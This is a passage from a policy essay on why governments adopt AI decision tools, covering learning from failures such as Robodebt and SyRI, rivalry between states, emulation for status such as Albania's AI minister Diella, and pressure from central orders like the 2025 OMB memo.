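Governments can learn from failure too. In *Failures*, Volden (2016) studied American welfare-to-work policies from 1997 to 2002. When two states had the same policy and it failed in one of them, by measures such as employment among recipients, the other state became much more likely to abandon it. The effect was stronger when the two states were ideologically similar and when the other state had a more professional legislature. In the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, Volden goes further, saying that states learn from others' failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures". If the same holds for software, the small governments least able to test a tool are also the least likely to notice that it failed elsewhere.

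AI decision tools have produced some well-documented failures. The most notorious is Robodebt, which Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It spread the annual pay recorded by the tax office evenly over the year, then compared it with the income that people had reported to the benefits agency. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then claimed benefits while out of work for the next six months, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The system would then demand repayment of benefits that had been correctly paid, and people had to prove that they did not owe the money.

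The system wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people, according to Recanati. It ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. It was unlawful, and a royal commission reported on it in July 2023. The system used simple arithmetic, so a government could not dismiss the failure as a flaw peculiar to one company's model.

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) failed for a different reason. It combined government data to flag people who might be committing fraud, and a court ruled in 2020 that it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling is therefore a serious warning to other European governments, but it has no legal force in the United States. The court also did not determine how accurately SyRI detected fraud. A government that learned only from the ruling might conclude that it could use a similar tool under a better law.

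These two cases belong to a larger group. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Thirty-one had been in use, nine ended after a pilot, and three ended during development. The other 18 were subject to bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, that appeared to come before any use.

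| Reason for stopping | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
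| Other | 5 |

Several reasons applied to many of the systems, so the numbers add up to more than 61. The list has no category for another government's bad experience, although that could have prompted some of the doubts about effectiveness. Most of the reasons are local: residents, journalists or courts intervened, or the tool disappointed its own users.

A cancellation rate can't be calculated from the 61 cases, because nobody knows how many systems were in use. Redden and colleagues also finished collecting cases in September 2020, before governments had generative AI.

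### Whether failure in one place stopped adoption in another

Four of the cancelled systems tried to predict which children were at risk of abuse or neglect, or which families needed help. New Zealand decided against its system in 2015, after about three years of work. Illinois and the London borough of Hackney began projects that year, which Illinois dropped in 2017 and Hackney in 2019. Denmark considered a model from the municipality of Gladsaxe in 2017 and rejected it in 2018. Judging by these dates, each government seems to have given up only after its own project disappointed it.

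But the sample makes governments look worse at learning than they are, because only adoptions that went ahead despite a known failure are easy to trace. A government that read about New Zealand and never started a project would not appear among the cancellations, and probably not anywhere else.

In 2015, Michigan stopped using its MiDAS system for automated fraud assessments after it had wrongly accused thousands of unemployment claimants. Australia introduced Robodebt the following year and, like Michigan, left people to prove their innocence. During the pandemic, New York began giving unemployment claims risk scores and provided for later review, which could be a lesson from Michigan or a coincidence. Michigan's experience did not prevent either system, though it may have discouraged other governments without anyone recording it.

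When governments do study failures elsewhere, they may decide to adopt AI more carefully rather than reject it. *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023), a study by Canada's Institute on Governance, examined eleven cases from several countries, including Robodebt and SyRI. It found recurring causes such as basic technical errors, disregard for existing law and changes to eligibility rules to suit the software. The study assumed that avoiding AI was not realistic, so its lessons, though useful, are better suited to improving the next system than to preventing it. Redden and colleagues would go further by requiring any agency that proposes a system to explain publicly how it has dealt with earlier failures of the same kind.

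The Canadian study's cases included tools that Arkansas and Idaho used to decide how much home care disabled people received. In November 2025, Australia made a similar tool mandatory for older people. Human assessors collect the information, and the Integrated Assessment Tool determines each person's level of funding. Assessors could not override the result, even when someone whose health had deteriorated came out with less support. By the time of a Senate inquiry in 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review.

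Australia could learn from its own Robodebt failure as well as from the American ones. The royal commission on the scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review. The government accepted the recommendation but had not carried it out by September 2026, The Medical Republic reported in *No more Robodebt*. Meanwhile, a bill on disability insurance proposed letting computer systems make decisions that involve discretion. Australia abandoned the debt scheme but kept the wider practice of letting software make decisions, and so far it has corrected the aged-care tool instead of cancelling it. In October 2026 the national ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open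 a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, more than a year after the tool became mandatory.

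## Competition between rival governments

Competition, unlike learning, can push a government to adopt an AI decision tool it would rather do without. This pressure exists only if a rival's adoption leaves the government worse off without the tool, and if adopting it would recover some of the loss. A city whose neighbour uses AI to approve building plans in half the time faces no such pressure if no builder would move as a result. It also faces none if its builders are leaving for cheaper land, because faster permits wouldn't keep them.

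### Which state functions face the pressure

Some state functions meet this condition much better than others. The ratings below are inferred from what a rival could gain and do not measure AI adoption.

| Function | What a rival's AI could cost a government that keeps human decision-makers | Pressure to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence | Warning time, or an advantage in a conflict | Strong |
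| Business permits and services | Companies that can choose where to build | Moderate for mobile companies, weak for everyone else |
| Tax administration | Mobile companies and their profits | Moderate at most, and sometimes against adoption |
| Benefit eligibility | Very little, since few people move house for a quicker decision | Weak |
| Child protection | Almost nothing | Very weak |

An army whose analysts need hours to identify a threat is in more danger once an adversary's software can do it in minutes. Even between militaries, though, the pressure to match a rival's AI depends on whether the technology favours attackers or defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defenders have a large advantage, a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack, so neither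 state has to spend much. AI that mainly helped defenders would therefore put less pressure on rivals to match it.

For business services, competitive pressure depends on whether the customer can leave. A manufacturer comparing three sites can favour the country with the quickest permits, but a homeowner who wants an extension can't. Governments do compete for investors. *Competing for Capital*, by Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, attributes the spread of bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors extensive legal rights, to competition among potential host countries, mostly developing ones. But a treaty offers investors far more than a faster permit does, so this is only weak evidence that the same rivalry would spread software.

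The effect of competition on AI adoption in tax administration is harder to predict. Software that makes returns easier to file might attract companies, while software that catches more evasion gives them a reason to leave. Rivalry would slow adoption of the second kind, as it did with restaurant smoking bans.

*Using Geographic Information Systems to Study Interstate Competition* (Berry and Baybeck, 2005) provides the best evidence about welfare benefits. Earlier studies of American states usually gave every neighbouring state equal weight. Berry and Baybeck argued that this method can't detect competition, because a state should worry only about neighbours that could attract many of its residents, which depends on where those residents live. They used mapping software to measure this, and found that state lotteries spread through competition rather than learning, but found no evidence of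 competition in the level of welfare benefits.

A lottery player can cross a state border to buy a ticket and return the same day, whereas a welfare claimant would have to move. This may explain why states would compete over lottery prices but not over welfare payments. Knight and Schiff's *Spatial Competition and Cross-border Shopping* models lottery players who weigh the cost of travel against the value of the ticket, and predicts that ticket sales respond most to prices in small states with densely populated borders. If states do not compete over how much they pay claimants, they are unlikely to compete over whether a person or a program checks the claim. Fraud detection is a partial exception, because fraudsters who file claims online can easily target another state instead.

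Competition can also leave neighbours with different policies. Agrawal and Trandel (2017), in *A Spatial Model with Discrete Policy Choices That May Not Match*, study governments deciding whether to legalise an activity that residents of neighbouring places can travel to pay for. In their model, one government's decision to legalise can make a nearby government less likely to do so. Something similar could happen with AI if one small country used an automated registry to attract most of a region's online company registrations. A neighbouring country might then have too little business left to justify building its own registry.

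### A game between two governments

A simple game shows how rivalry can lead two governments to automate when both would prefer not to. Governments A and B each choose whether to keep human decision-makers or automate. The numbers measure how well each government does overall, including security, money and the quality of its decisions.

| | B keeps human decision-makers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
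| **A keeps human decision-makers** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

1. If B keeps its human decision-makers, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by not automating.
2. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by not automating.
3. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way.
4. Both automate and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had.

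This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good judgment and a perfect evaluation of the tool would not prevent it. But the result depends on A's payoff falling from 3 to 1 if B automates while A keeps its staff. In child protection, A's payoff for keeping its staff would stay at about 3 whatever B did, so A could choose the method it preferred.

The result also depends on the tool working. Suppose the software is immature, and its errors reduce the payoff of any government that uses it by 2 points. A now gets 2 instead of 4 if it automates alone, and 0 instead of 2 if both automate. Each government does better by keeping human decision-makers, whatever the other does, so both stay at 3. With these payoffs, any loss from errors above 1 point is enough to stop the race. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS system show that early errors can be expensive.

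However, errors may only delay automation. Suppose they reduce the payoff from automating by 2 points in the first year and by half a point in the second, when a better version of the AI comes out. Both governments will automate in the second year and get 1.5 points each that year. Whatever B does in the first year, A gets one point more by waiting than by rushing. If B also waits, A gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 over the two years by waiting and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 by waiting and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 by rushing.

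If automating first brought an advantage worth more than 1 point in later years, A would rush despite the errors. A city that buys its permit software late probably loses little, because it gets a version that early buyers helped to debug. An army that falls behind may not get the chance to catch up. The case for automating quickly is therefore much stronger in defence than in most of civilian government, though the real payoffs are uncertain.

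### What happened to the race in corporate tax

Corporate tax is a good test of such reasoning, because economists predicted decades ago that governments would race to cut it. Genschel (2002), in *Globalization, Tax Competition, and the Welfare State*, reports that many scholars in the 1990s expected total taxation to fall and the burden to shift from capital, which can move, to workers and consumers, who mostly can't. Some models predicted that the tax rate on capital would fall to zero.

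Corporate tax rates fell, but not to zero. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026), the average headline rate dropped from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, and has stayed close to 21.2% since 2020. Revenue held up better than rates. Corporate taxes brought in an average of 17.3% of all tax revenue in 2023, which the OECD describes in *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) as above earlier peaks. Genschel found that total tax revenue in 16 rich countries rose from about 32% of national income in 1970 to about 40% in 1998.

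Whether tax competition shifted the burden from capital to labour is more contested. In Genschel's figures, average effective tax rates rose on both. Plümper and Troeger (2012), in *Tax Competition and Income Inequality*, conclude that competition did shift the burden, although governments never stopped taxing capital.

Genschel also warns that stable tax revenue does not prove competition had no effect. Governments in the 1980s and 1990s had to pay for pensions, unemployment and growing debts, and without competition they would have taxed capital more heavily. Similarly, a government that still employs caseworkers ten years from now may have used AI to automate more than it wanted to.

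Several things stopped the race short, and some of them would work differently for AI:

- **Budget needs.** Governments could not afford to give up the revenue. Genschel describes how they cut headline rates in the 1980s while closing deductions and loopholes, so that most reforms at least broke even.
- **Limited mobility.** Troeger (2013), in *Tax Competition and the Myth of the ‘Race to the Bottom’*, points out that many companies need a particular skilled workforce or have to be near their customers. They stay put even when another country is cheaper.
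- **Fairness and size.** Plümper, Troeger and Winner (2009), in *Why is There No Race to the Bottom in Capital Taxation?*, studied 23 rich countries from 1975 to 2004. Their model includes voters who resent paying more so that companies can pay less. The least constrained government needs to go only slightly below the lowest rate among the others, so even the winner of the race has no reason to reach zero.
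- **A common floor.** More than 140 jurisdictions agreed on a global minimum tax of 15%. The OECD suggested in 2024 that anticipation of it may have helped to steady rates, according to Transfer Pricing News' *Global minimum tax led to stabilized corporate tax rates*.

Of the limits on tax competition, budget pressure is the least likely to apply to AI. A tax cut costs a government money at once, whereas governments often buy AI to save money. The same shortage of funds that kept corporate tax rates from falling would push a benefits office towards automation, whether or not it had a rival. Companies' limited mobility should still restrain competition, because a company that won't move for a lower tax bill is unlikely to move for a faster permit. A lack of staff who can buy and run the software could also slow governments down. Local officials in Pennsylvania named this barrier most often.

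### Restraint among rivals who know each other

Norms among governments can also weaken competition. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2014), in *How Socialization Attenuates Tax Competition*, tested this in Switzerland, where the 26 cantons set their own income taxes and compete openly. Before proposing a tax cut for high earners, Zurich's finance minister ordered a report comparing Zurich's rates with those of the other cantons, and its findings became a leading argument in the parliamentary debate.

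Most cantons' finance ministers also meet several times a year in regional conferences. Membership depends on geography and goes back decades, so ministers can't have joined because they dislike tax competition. Gilardi and Wasserfallen used commuting between cantons to identify rivals, because where many people commute between two cantons, others can move from one to the other without changing jobs. They then gave extra weight either to rivals in the same conference or to rivals outside it.

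For people earning 150,000 Swiss francs, a canton's tax rate moved by about 0.44 percentage points for each one-point change in its rivals' average rate the year before, when that average gave extra weight to rivals outside the conference. When it gave extra weight to rivals inside the conference, the figure was 0.14 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern held for incomes above about 90,000 francs but not below, which fits the idea that cantons compete for the rich.

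Interviews gave some idea of what happens in the meetings, which these statistics can't show. A former minister said the conferences were not cartels, though some members regularly argued that the cantons were harming themselves by competing on tax. When Obwalden tried to charge the rich a lower rate than everyone else, other ministers made their annoyance clear. They didn't expect to stop Obwalden, but they wanted to discourage other cantons from copying it.

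The two-government game shows why repeated contact might help. Suppose A and B both keep human decision-makers, and each will automate permanently if the other does. A government that automates first gets 4 points instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. It does at least as well by keeping human decision-makers if it values each year at least half as much as the one before.

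Norms of restraint work only if each side can see what the other has done. Swiss ministers can look up one another's tax rates, and neighbouring cities could probably find out whether a permit office still has human reviewers. Norms are least likely to work between intelligence agencies, where the pressure to automate is strongest, because agencies hide their tools and neither side could be sure that the other was holding back.

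### The argument that stronger states will need AI

Some people want governments to adopt AI because their rivals will. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) argues that debates about AI and national power focus on computing power, energy, talent and capital, and neglect the civil service. McBride, a policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute think tank, expects states that rebuild their bureaucracies around AI to make better decisions faster. That would help them deter enemies, build infrastructure and manage economic disruption. They could also export their systems and set the standards that other governments follow.

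McBride sees four contenders: the United States, China, the European Union and India. The United States leads in advanced AI but has no clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy. China has strong AI companies, effective digital government and experience of selling it abroad. The European Union depends on American technology but is good at shared digital identity and data systems. India has built cheap, open digital public services that many developing countries have adopted. McBride worries most about a scenario in which the United States withdraws or fails to invest, the European Union falls short, and China builds the digital infrastructure for most of the world's governments.

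Much of McBride's argument doesn't depend on competition between countries. A civil service that can plan a power grid well is worth having even if no other country improves its own. Rivalry does matter for deterrence and for who sets the standards, since only one country's standard can prevail. McBride also calls the transformation inevitable. If it is, rivalry can determine who designs the new bureaucracies but can't be the reason governments adopt them.

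The essay also gives no measurements of how much AI has strengthened any civil service. Its history of bureaucracy makes a general link between capable administration and national power plausible, but that is far from enough to show that a country will lose power by keeping human caseworkers in its benefit offices.

Some arguments about government hiring make a similar appeal to rivalry. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), an opinion piece on the American government's planned reserve of AI specialists, compares an AI model trained in China to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

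### Whether rivalry changes what agencies do

The American government has officially adopted this argument. In July 2025 it published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose goals include faster adoption of AI in government, and specifically in the Department of Defense. In the White House's announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". The plan has more than 90 policy actions and compares the AI race to the space race, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025).

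A plan with this framing uses one justification for two very different kinds of adoption. If China's armed forces use AI, the Pentagon could plausibly be worse off without it. It is hard to see how China's use of AI in its welfare offices would harm an American agency that processes food aid. Even the idea of a single race is open to question. In the Washington think tank Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the speakers discuss how the two countries' AI strategies differ.

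Officials who run AI systems often give reasons other than foreign competition for using them. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on a conference of federal technology staff that October. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges and strong safeguards. He mentioned China and Russia, but as a reason to regulate AI. A State Department official praised a chatbot for saving staff about two hours a week. An adviser at the border agency, whose work is much closer to national security, wanted to keep humans involved.

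These are a few remarks from one event, and officials may not know or admit why their agencies received money for AI. Still, the remarks fit the earlier point about budgets. If staff cuts are removing human review at the Department of Agriculture, an agreement with China to slow down would not restore it.

Federal spending is consistent with either explanation. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) describes significant growth in AI contracts and "some alignment" with the action plan. But contracts would probably have grown anyway as the models improved and the workforce shrank. Rivalry has also not always decided what the military buys. In mid-July 2026 large defence contractors were ordered to remove products made by Anthropic, a leading American AI company, from software used in weapons and control systems. The Pentagon changed course about a month later, according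 to ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026). A government concerned only with keeping ahead of China would probably not have given those orders.

Some evidence suggests that rivalry changes governments' behaviour. In *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, edited by Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025), Zhenyu Wang compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Wang concludes that the more sharply a country's leaders perceive foreign competition in AI, the more they invest in the state's capacity to raise resources, enforce policy, deliver services and gather information. Wang also describes a feedback loop in which these investments strengthen the leaders' belief that they are in a race. If that is right, talk of a race can change budgets even where the rival poses no real threat to the function being funded.

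Four countries are too few to separate the effect of perceived rivalry from those of wealth, ambition or the size of the local technology industry. Much of the investment goes into domestic AI industries and infrastructure, which a country can build without automating any official decisions. The study is therefore better evidence of a link between rivalry and spending on AI than of one between rivalry and automated decisions.

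Tax politics gives a reason to be suspicious when governments say competition forced their decisions. Troeger notes that politicians often cite competition to justify tax cuts for companies, and quotes Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, who promised the lowest rate of any major economy when he cut Britain's corporate tax rate from 30% to 28% in 2007. Competition may have forced such cuts, or it may have given governments a respectable argument for cuts they already wanted.

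Comparing agencies could help to show whether rivalry between governments drives their adoption of AI. If it does, defence and intelligence agencies should have moved decisions to AI faster than benefit offices since 2025, after allowing for differences in budgets and available tools. They should also have sped up after a rival made a visible advance. If benefit offices with the deepest staff cuts automated just as quickly, rivalry was probably not the reason.

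## Emulation for status and legitimacy

Emulation could spread AI decision tools to parts of government that face little competition. A benefit office loses nothing when an office in another state automates, but its director may still want the system that well-regarded offices have. Auditors and journalists may also ask fewer questions about a system that respected governments have already bought.

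### Why organisations grow alike

The standard account comes from sociology. Max Weber called bureaucracy an iron cage because he feared it controlled people so efficiently that they would be unable to escape it. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that the state and the professions had replaced efficiency in the marketplace as the forces spreading bureaucracy.

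"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as funders. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share a training and take the same ideas from one employer to the next. Mimetic and normative pressure cover most of what diffusion scholars call emulation. Paradoxically, managers who each try sensibly to change their organisations end up making them more similar.

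DiMaggio and Powell linked this similarity to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology. Both conditions fit AI decision tools well. A benefit office has to pay people quickly and also catch fraud, and few of its staff can judge a machine-learning model. But applying the theory to AI is an inference, since the theory is decades older than the tools.

Bad results may not deter a government that emulates others, because it responds to who adopted a system rather than to how well it worked. Suppose a respected city's fraud-detection system turns out to cut off many honest claimants. A neighbour that bought the system because of its apparent results, or because it took the city's purchase as evidence of quality (an informational cascade), should now drop it. But a neighbour that bought it to resemble the city has little reason to drop it until the city does. Better evaluations would therefore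 do less to correct emulation than to correct a cascade.

Emulation probably matters more as a policy spreads. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, reason that late adopters are more likely to emulate because a long list of adopters is itself a sign that the policy is appropriate. Early buyers of an AI tool might study its results, while later buyers choose it because it has become accepted. If so, research on the first few dozen purchases would understate emulation. Counting earlier adopters would not be enough to detect emulation, because a government can also take a long list as evidence that the tool works.

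### What a ranking can do

Rankings show officials which governments are ahead of theirs. The best evidence that rankings change behaviour comes from business regulation. In 2006 the World Bank published its first full Ease of Doing Business ranking, which placed countries higher if their rules made it quicker and cheaper to start and run a company. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) describes how leaders began to set public targets, such as King Abdullah's goal of putting Saudi Arabia in the top ten by 2010. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms.

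Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They rose 11 places in the index, while the others fell 13. Each of their reforms also gained nearly twice as many places as a reform elsewhere, which suggests that they chose reforms the index would reward. But Doshi and colleagues had no start dates for the committees, and governments already keen on deregulation may have been more likely to set one up.

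In a second test, Doshi and colleagues examined whether reform sped up once the full ranking appeared. They used four measures of how hard it is to start a business: the number of procedures, the days they take, their cost and the minimum capital. All four were already improving. After allowing for that trend, the researchers found a break in 2006 only for procedures and cost. They estimate that there were about 2% fewer procedures and that costs were about 5% lower than the trend would predict, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. They call the effects modest. They also note that the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually since 2002, which makes a sharp break hard to detect.

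An experiment gives clearer evidence of why governments might care about their rank. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 investment professionals in the United States the same four economic facts about an unnamed country, which was really India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw a rank of 30 was about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than the group that saw 130, and the group that saw no rank was about 1 point more willing. A rank of 30 had no measurable advantage over no rank. If investors behave the same way in practice, rankings put the most pressure on governments near the bottom.

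Fear of losing investors is a form of competition, so this evidence does not separate status from competition as a motive. A finance minister may want a better rank to attract foreign capital, to satisfy national pride, or both.

Several organisations now rank governments on their readiness for AI. It is unclear whether these rankings change how governments behave, and there are reasons to expect them to have less effect than the World Bank's index. That index received 65% of the media mentions that Doshi and colleagues counted for eight comparable indices, and it measured things a ministry could change by rewriting a rule. Also, few investors are likely to care whether a benefit office uses AI.

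The effect of an index would also depend on what it scores. If it gives points for having a national strategy, a government can rise in the ranking by publishing one, without changing how it makes decisions. An index that counted automated services would create more pressure to delegate decisions to AI. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing the items an index scores with similar items it leaves out. If governments improve only on the scored items, and shortly before each edition, the ranking is probably responsible.

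### Summits, professional networks and consultants

Summits give governments an audience for their AI projects and give visitors examples to copy. The World Governments Summit meets in the United Arab Emirates, which has its own national programme for AI agents in government. In January 2026 the summit and the consultancy Arthur D. Little published *Adoption Of A.I. in Local Governments*, a framework for bringing AI into city administration. It acknowledges high costs and privacy concerns, but its examples are cities that have used such tools successfully, so it has the same bias as suppliers' case studies. The number of cities that have acted on its advice is unknown.

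Professional networks are harder to classify. Gilardi and Wasserfallen describe research in which powerful experts help establish a policy as the proper thing to do by advocating it at venues provided by international organisations. But the same meetings can spread news of a policy's results, including bad ones.

*Making Sense of AI Benefits* (Madan and Ashok, 2025) provides direct evidence about consultants and AI. It used 272 survey responses and 38 interviews to study what leads Canadian public administrators to see AI as beneficial, concentrating on machine learning and language processing. Pressure from consultants contributed significantly to every institutional pressure the study measured.

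However, only one of those institutional pressures had a significant effect on how beneficial administrators thought AI was. Madan and Ashok call it service coercive pressure, and it reflects demands on public services. They conclude that demand drives the early stages of adoption more than the promotion of new technology does.

This result counts against the idea that consultants convince officials of AI's benefits by pointing to its use elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against emulation itself, because Madan and Ashok measured beliefs about benefits, not purchases, and an agency can buy AI to look modern without believing in the benefits. The link between consultants and institutional pressure could also arise because agencies that already feel pressure hire more consultants.

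### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella is the most conspicuous case of AI as a government symbol. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's online portal, where it appears as a woman in traditional dress. By September it had helped to issue 36,600 digital documents, according to official figures in Dawn (2025). That month Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would decide all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Firstpost reported that ministries would hand over the awards step by step, but the government did not disclose how much human oversight would remain.

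The legal arrangement was much more conventional. Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a decree of 19 September made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. Parliament passed the cabinet's programme with 82 votes in a 140-seat chamber. The session lasted 25 minutes and the opposition boycotted the vote, according to Fortune (2025).

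Diella's actual work seems to have changed little. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told DW that it was "just a chatbot" and that nobody outside knew what data it relied on or who maintained it. In January 2026 it was still helping people apply for services and would "soon" be able to summarise bids for tenders, according to Alfapress' *New York Times*, an Albanian summary of the newspaper's reporting. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described evaluating tenders as something Diella would do eventually.

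The investigation in that headline concerns the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Two were placed under house arrest in December 2025, Tirana Times reported. The accusations concern the agency's own purchases and do not show that anyone manipulated Diella. But they expose a weakness in the original promise, because software can't remove human influence from tenders if nobody checks the people who choose, build and maintain it.

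Rama has also changed his emphasis. At the United Nations in September 2026, he again described Albania as the first country to bring an AI tool into the structure of government, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). But he added that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that a human institution and a named person must answer for every decision that affects the public. This requirement is hard to reconcile with an AI that makes all decisions on tenders.

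Status is a plausible motive for Albania's appointment of an AI system as a minister. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and EUISS (2025), the Union's own security research institute, interpreted the appointment as an attempt to showcase innovation and "EU-minded modernity". No other country had appointed an AI minister, so Albania was not copying a particular government. Prime Minister Edi Rama seems to have been appealing to a wider idea of what a modern European state looks like. Fighting corruption was probably a motive too, since Albania has a serious corruption problem that it must reduce to qualify for membership.

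There is little sign that the idea of an AI minister spread. When the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discussed Diella, no other country had taken the same step, and governments in the western Balkans were watching with curiosity and caution. Ordinary procurement tools, without a ministerial title, are more common. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) lists several, including Brazil's Alice, which looks for fraud in tenders, and software that Portugal's Court of Auditors uses to save staff time. These tools are not evidence that other governments followed Albania.

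### Announcing a practice and using it

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation announces a practice it barely uses. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan's essay on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", which appears in *The New Institutionalism in Organizational Analysis* (1991). An organisation can win approval by adopting the structures outsiders expect while its staff carry on much as before. Diella fits this description so far, because the cabinet acquired an AI member but there is no public evidence that the software has awarded a contract.

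Business regulation shows the same gap on a larger scale. Doshi and colleagues cite research that found the World Bank's measures of formal rules were largely unrelated to what companies reported in surveys. Some companies in countries ranked poorly for construction permits got permits faster than companies in countries ranked higher. A government could therefore rise in the ranking without making permits much easier to get.

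If AI spreads in this way, copying will lead governments to adopt AI labels and strategies faster, but officials will still make the decisions. Emulation would therefore be a weak route to gradual disempowerment, and any count based on announcements would exaggerate how much influence had passed to AI.

But an announcement can also change what officials do later. A minister who has promised an AI system needs a budget for staff and a contract to build it. Once the contractor delivers the software, officials who would rather not use it have to explain why the government bought it. The wish to imitate may also fade before the contract ends, since the study of American smoking restrictions found that a bigger city's example soon lost much of its influence.

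Suppose 50 governments announce AI tools for awarding contracts, but only five let the software decide anything in the first year. Counting announcements would overstate delegation tenfold. Suppose also that the budgets behind the other 45 announcements give each government a 10% chance every year of starting to use its software for decisions. After five years, about 18 more governments would have done so. The 10% is an illustration, and the true rate could be close to zero, but measuring it would take more than first-year data.

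The World Bank's ranking offers some support for this second possibility. It left dozens of countries with reform committees, and the number of procedures needed to start a business fell, though only modestly and only on paper.

Albania's plans have grown since Diella's appointment. In November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. Rama announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in the new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan for 83 more assistants by the end of 2026, each serving one member of parliament. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses in debates.

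Most of these are further announcements, and none shows that AI has begun to award tenders. Unlike a cabinet title, though, a new procurement system needs staff and money. If the government eventually lets software assess bids, the quality of its past records will matter a great deal. Brojka warns that an AI trained on tenders with hidden corruption would learn to favour the bidders who benefited from it, and would make their success look legitimate.

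## Pressure from funders, central governments and exporters

A government that adopts an AI decision tool for status can announce it and do little more, as Albania largely seems to have done so far with its AI minister. That is harder when a higher government wants a compliance plan, or a lender holds back money until the software is in use. Scholars often call this kind of pressure coercion, but the term can cover three different things: orders from a higher government, conditions attached to money, and promotion by exporting states and companies.

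Funders, central governments and exporters differ in what a government or agency loses by refusing them. An agency that refuses a central government's order breaks a rule. A government that rejects a funder's conditions loses the money, which may be a small sum or may pay for next month's welfare benefits. A government that turns down an exporter's offer loses only the product, unless the exporter also controls something else the government needs. Promotion alone is therefore persuasion rather than coercion, and it usually appeals to results elsewhere, fear of rivals or the wish to look modern.

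### The order to federal agencies

On 3 April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered American federal agencies to speed up their use of AI. Its order, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies to every executive department and agency, including independent regulators, but not to AI inside national security systems. Large agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Every agency must appoint a Chief AI Officer to promote the technology, and most must keep an annual inventory of their AI uses.

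OMB's order means American agencies can no longer ignore AI, but they can still choose what to use it for. It did not require any agency to buy a particular tool or automate a particular decision. An agency could probably comply by giving its staff a drafting assistant and leaving every decision to its officials. Australia's mandatory aged-care tool left officials much less choice.

The order also gives agencies a reason to refuse some tools. They must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people, and stop using any such system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. But OMB also wants agency heads to let officials throughout their agencies accept risks, so that they can act quickly. Officials under pressure to adopt AI may therefore also judge whether it is safe enough.

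Agencies must share the custom-built code and models they use with the rest of the federal government, unless a law, a contract or a security risk prevents it. This requirement could make copying between agencies much cheaper. If one agency pays for a model that ranks benefit claims, a second could get it for little more than the cost of adapting it. Pooled purchasing could have a similar effect.

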